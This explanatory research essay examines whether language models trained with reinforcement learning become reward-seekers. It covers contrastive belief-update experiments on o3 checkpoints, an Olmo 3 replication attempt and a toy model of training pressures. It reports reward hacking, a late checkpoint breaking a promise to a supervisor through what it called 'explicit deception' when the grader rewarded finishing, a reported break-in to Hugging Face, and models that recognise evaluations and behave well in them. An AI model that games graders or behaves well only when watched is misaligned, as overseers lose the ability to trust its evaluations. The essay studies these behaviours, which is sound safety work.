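In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that people too readily assume that trained agents seek reward. He reasoned that training updates strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded actions. Suppose a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin. While it does this, its network is processing information about rubbish, bins and arm movements, so the update strengthens the links among those, whether or not the network represents reward.

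An agent need not aim to seize control of its reward counter, even if doing so would earn the highest possible score. If it never tampered with the counter in training, no update strengthened the computations that lead to tampering. A more capable agent might understand that tampering would earn reward and still have no reason to do it. It might even avoid tampering because the resulting updates would change its goals. CoinRun fits this argument well, since the agent was rewarded for collecting coins but learned to run right.

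The strongest reply accepts that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, and applies this to models that already know what a grader is. A language model has read about reinforcement learning, unit tests and reward models before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it can reason about what the grader probably checks. If that reasoning leads to a high score, the update strengthens it too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the habit of reasoning this way is useful in almost every environment, whereas a trick for one kind of task is useful only there. They expect more training to make models more likely to discover the habit and rely on it.

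Turner's conclusion therefore holds for the boat and the rubbish robot but doesn't settle what happens to a language model. An intermediate view in the discussion in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* is that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wants to solve the task in certain coding contexts and probably wouldn't short-circuit its own reward if it could. But the trend from GPT-3 to o3 suggests that training could turn sufficiently capable models into at least partial "fitness-seekers". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses this term for models with motivations, such as reward-seeking, that training tends to preserve because of the behaviour they produce. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that such models will arise, partly because developers can arrange training so that intended motivations score nearly as well.

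### Hacking without seeking, and seeking without hacking

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes "reward hacking" from "reward-seeking", terms that people often use interchangeably although either can occur without the other. Reward hacking refers to what the model does, while reward-seeking refers to why it does it: the model reasons about what would earn high reward and acts on the answer.

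| | Does not reason about reward | Reasons about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as intended | Solves a coding task without considering how it will be scored | Sees that it could hard-code answers to the tests, expects a grader to catch this, and refrains |
| Hacks | The CoastRunners boat circles the lagoon | Sees that it could hard-code answers to the tests, concludes that this would score higher, and does it |

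The detectors described earlier are meant to catch the cases in the bottom row. In both top-row cases, the model could submit the same code and earn the same reward, so a behavioural log would distinguish them only if the model wrote down its reasons.

Meinke argues that the top-right case matters because it generalises badly. A competent reward-seeker behaves well while it expects a grader to catch bad behaviour, but may stop behaving well when it expects the grader to be absent or easy to fool. Meinke cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. Training presumably never rewarded that action, and in Meinke's account the models arrived at it by reasoning about how to get a high score.

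Written reasoning gives some evidence of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues describe a late checkpoint from o3's training that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. In tests designed to elicit such behaviour, two checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so at least some of those actions came without written reasoning about a grader.

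When reasoning does appear, it can be hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that by the end of the same kind of training, some of the reasoning was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model believed it was in an alignment evaluation. A model can also recognise a test but misjudge what the test rewards, for instance by concluding that it should follow a dangerous instruction.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

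Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted a measure that did not depend on the model's explanations. If a model pursues what the grader rewards, changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour. They could not simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because capable models may treat this as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer.

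They changed the beliefs by further training:

1. They described an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one of two coding styles, such as double quotation marks over single ones.
2. A language model expanded the description into about 4,600 documents, including blog posts, memos and news articles, with about 10 million tokens in total.
3. They produced a matching set in which another party, such as users, prefers the opposite style.
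4. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on both sets, and a second copy on sets with the two preferences swapped.
5. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used a given style.

The documents describe what each party wants and never how AI models behave, so a model that only imitated them would have no behaviour to copy. The second party is included to rule out another explanation. In early experiments with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. A model that cares only about users could similarly infer what they want from what the grader wants. Putting users' and the grader's wishes in direct conflict prevents the model from making that inference.

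Take one of the two styles. Let a be the share of answers that use it from the copy that learned that the grader prefers it, and let b be the share from the copy that learned the reverse. Højmark and colleagues measure the gap as the difference between the log-odds of the two shares:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$$

A positive gap means the model's preference matches the grader's. The logarithm keeps the measure from flattening out when a style is already very rare or very common.

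To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps identified the correct party every time. On the three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the training to please users had worked least well. Their explanation is plausible, but it means a gap near zero doesn't prove that a model is indifferent to its grader.

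### What happened over o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from an o3 training run that developed the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles, six pairs of parties and two directions. They tested all 144 copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over those tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less, which is a useful control because a general improvement in absorbing the documents should have widened those gaps too. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks and a task about promises, but smaller and less certain on ethical dilemmas and longer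 programming exercises.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In the task about promises, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish the work only by breaking that promise. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference | Gap in log-odds |
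|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint did what it believed the grader wanted, whether that meant honesty or deception. The copy that believed the grader wanted honesty was honest, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. Anyone who tested only that copy would have seen it keep its promise 91 percent of the time. In one transcript from the other copy, the model recalled the leadership's rule against breaking commitments, reasoned that failing the tests would lose it the grader's approval, and called its own plan "explicit deception" before carrying it out. In a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the difference was again small early in training and large late in training.

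Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than the unmodified version did. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made it more honest regardless of what the grader rewards. The late checkpoint's rate stayed near its original level after it learned that the grader rewards finishing. The documents therefore did more than change one belief, and the difference between the two copies is more informative than either percentage.

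The reported uncertainty is also too small. The researchers give a probability of 1.000 that the average gap grew against every opposing party, but that calculation covers only chance in the sampled answers. It omits the variation that a different random seed might produce, because each combination of style, pair of parties and direction had only one trained copy. The coding result is unlikely to be a fluke, since it held across several styles and parties. The honesty result rests on far fewer trained copies, though a difference of 78 points could remain even if results varied a lot between seeds.

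A further check used models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. On one coding style, the average difference in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. According to the shorter account in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), this matches Redwood Research's impression that the Kimi model had absorbed hacking less strongly.

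The definition behind these measurements covers both models that value the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The two kinds behave alike while a grader is present, but they might respond differently to further training. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list by the same researchers, opens with the question of whether reward-seeking models are harder to align. The reasons to expect so are strongest for models that please their overseers now in order to achieve something later.

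### Good behaviour from models that recognise tests

Unlike the o3 checkpoints, released models have had safety training, and they behave much better in tests. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* summarises its evaluations of several such models. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 percent of runs, while GPT-6 Astra, released a few months later, did so in 0.17 percent. But Astra also wrote in 41 to 51 percent of samples that it might be in an evaluation, and Apollo Research had only three days for testing. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

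It reached a similar judgement about Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, which misbehaved less than its predecessors and mentioned being evaluated more often. When asked whether it was in an evaluation, Argon greeted the evaluators it assumed were reading its reasoning.

Neither result shows that the models would misbehave elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may be honest in it because it is honest everywhere. As in CoinRun before the coin was moved, the test and the good behaviour always appear together, and nobody has yet separated them. Changing what a model believes about its grader is one way to do so.

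Signals inside a model may offer further evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings that a monitor reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes. Researchers also found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones, and that the distinction sharpened over training. Pushing its activations away from the representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is evidence that the representation affected behaviour, which detection alone would not have provided.

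### An attempt with Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji reported an attempt to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, but the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.

| | o3 study | Olmo 3 attempt |
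|---|---|---|
| Model | OpenAI's o3, before safety training | Olmo 3, an open model |
| Checkpoints | Four, from early to late in one run | From before and after RLVR |
| How the beliefs were taught | Training all of the model's parameters | Training adapters, small sets of added parameters |
| Who can repeat it | People with access to OpenAI's checkpoints | Anyone, since the code, documents and outputs are public |
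| Change in siding with the grader | Increased | No increase found |

Any of several differences could explain this. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or too narrow a range of tasks, for a habit of thinking about graders to raise its reward. It may also have learned less about how graders work. Adapters alone probably don't explain the difference, because Højmark and colleagues used them on gpt-oss-120b and still found large gaps.

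The measurement could also have missed a real change. Højmark and colleagues found that models often failed to recall the documents during some tasks, and that the Kimi model's gap stayed fairly small even after it was trained to hack. A negative result would be convincing only if the test could detect the tendency in a version of Olmo 3 deliberately trained to please its grader.

Even so, vigji's result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always has this effect. Meinke, one of the o3 researchers, writes that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The published measurements support that for some frontier models, but they don't show how much training it takes, or what kind. Outsiders cannot repeat the o3 experiment, so open models are more useful for finding out.

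### Breaking a change into training pressures

If a trait such as reasoning about graders becomes more common, the team will want to know why. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits spread. The framework is meant to replace verbal arguments about what training favours with quantities that researchers can compare and test.

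A simplified model, much cruder than a real training run and separate from the framework's own equations, shows why a reward curve cannot display such pressures. Sort a policy's attempts into types, where type k has probability $p_k$ and reward $r_k$. Let each update multiply the probability of a type by $e^{\eta r_k}$ and rescale so that the total is 1. For a small step size η, each probability changes by about

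$$\Delta p_k \approx \eta\,p_k\,(r_k - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Let z be 1 for attempts that show the trait and 0 for the rest, and let q be the share that show it. Adding up the changes over all types with the trait gives the change in q, and weighting the changes by reward gives the change in the curve:

$$\Delta q \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(z, r) = \eta\,q(1-q)\,(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}), \qquad \Delta \bar r \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

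A trait spreads if attempts that show it earn more reward, on average, than attempts that don't. It spreads fastest when about half of attempts show it, and hardly at all when it is very rare. The rise in the reward curve depends only on how much rewards vary, whatever caused the variation.

Take three runs with pass-or-fail scoring in which half of all attempts pass at the start, and 20 percent of attempts reason about the grader:

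| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate with the trait | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Pass rate without it | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| Overall pass rate at the start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share with the trait once nearly all attempts pass | 28% | 20% | 12% |

In this model, training multiplies every passing attempt by the same factor, so the trait's final share equals its share among the attempts that passed at the start. In run A that is 14 out of 50. The three reward curves are identical, but the trait becomes more common in run A and less common in run C.

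Real networks use the same parameters for many tasks, so a pressure in one environment can change behaviour in another. A term for this spillover extends the formula:

$$\Delta q_i \approx \eta \sum_j K_{ij}\,\mathrm{Cov}_j(z, r)$$

Here $K_{ij}$ is how strongly training in environment j moves the trait in environment i. Suppose the covariance is 0.04 in coding tasks and −0.01 in chat, each environment affects itself with strength 1, and each affects the other with strength 0.5. In chat, the trait's share changes by η(−0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04) = +0.01η. The trait becomes more common in chat even though it lowers reward there, much as OpenAI's goblins spread to conversations without the Nerdy instructions. Separate reward curves for coding and chat would not show that the increase in chat came from training on coding tasks.

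The variety of training tasks may also affect which traits spread. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In that model, with enough variety, reward-seeking can become dominant even if it was very unlikely at the start. Suppose, for example, that reward-seeking starts out a thousandth as likely as a trick that works in only one of N equally common environments. A fixed amount of training multiplies a strategy's weight by $e^{10}$ if it earns reward in every environment, and by $e^{10/N}$ if it earns reward in only one.

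| Number of environments | Reward-seeking's final share against the trick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 10 | 89% |

But doing what the user intends also works across environments, and it would gain just as much from variety. If it always earned the same reward as reward-seeking, training would favour neither under the covariance formula, and the balance between them would depend on which was more likely at the start. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where graders are wrong, because only the reward-seeker earns the points for satisfying a mistaken grader. Correcting graders would reduce the pressure towards reward-seeking, while adding environments with the same flaws could increase it.

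To measure these pressures in a real run, a team must choose a trait and be able to recognise it in individual attempts. A word like "goblin" is easy to recognise. Reward-seeking is harder to count because the model may not write down its reasons, and contrastive training, which compares whole copies of a model, cannot label a single attempt.
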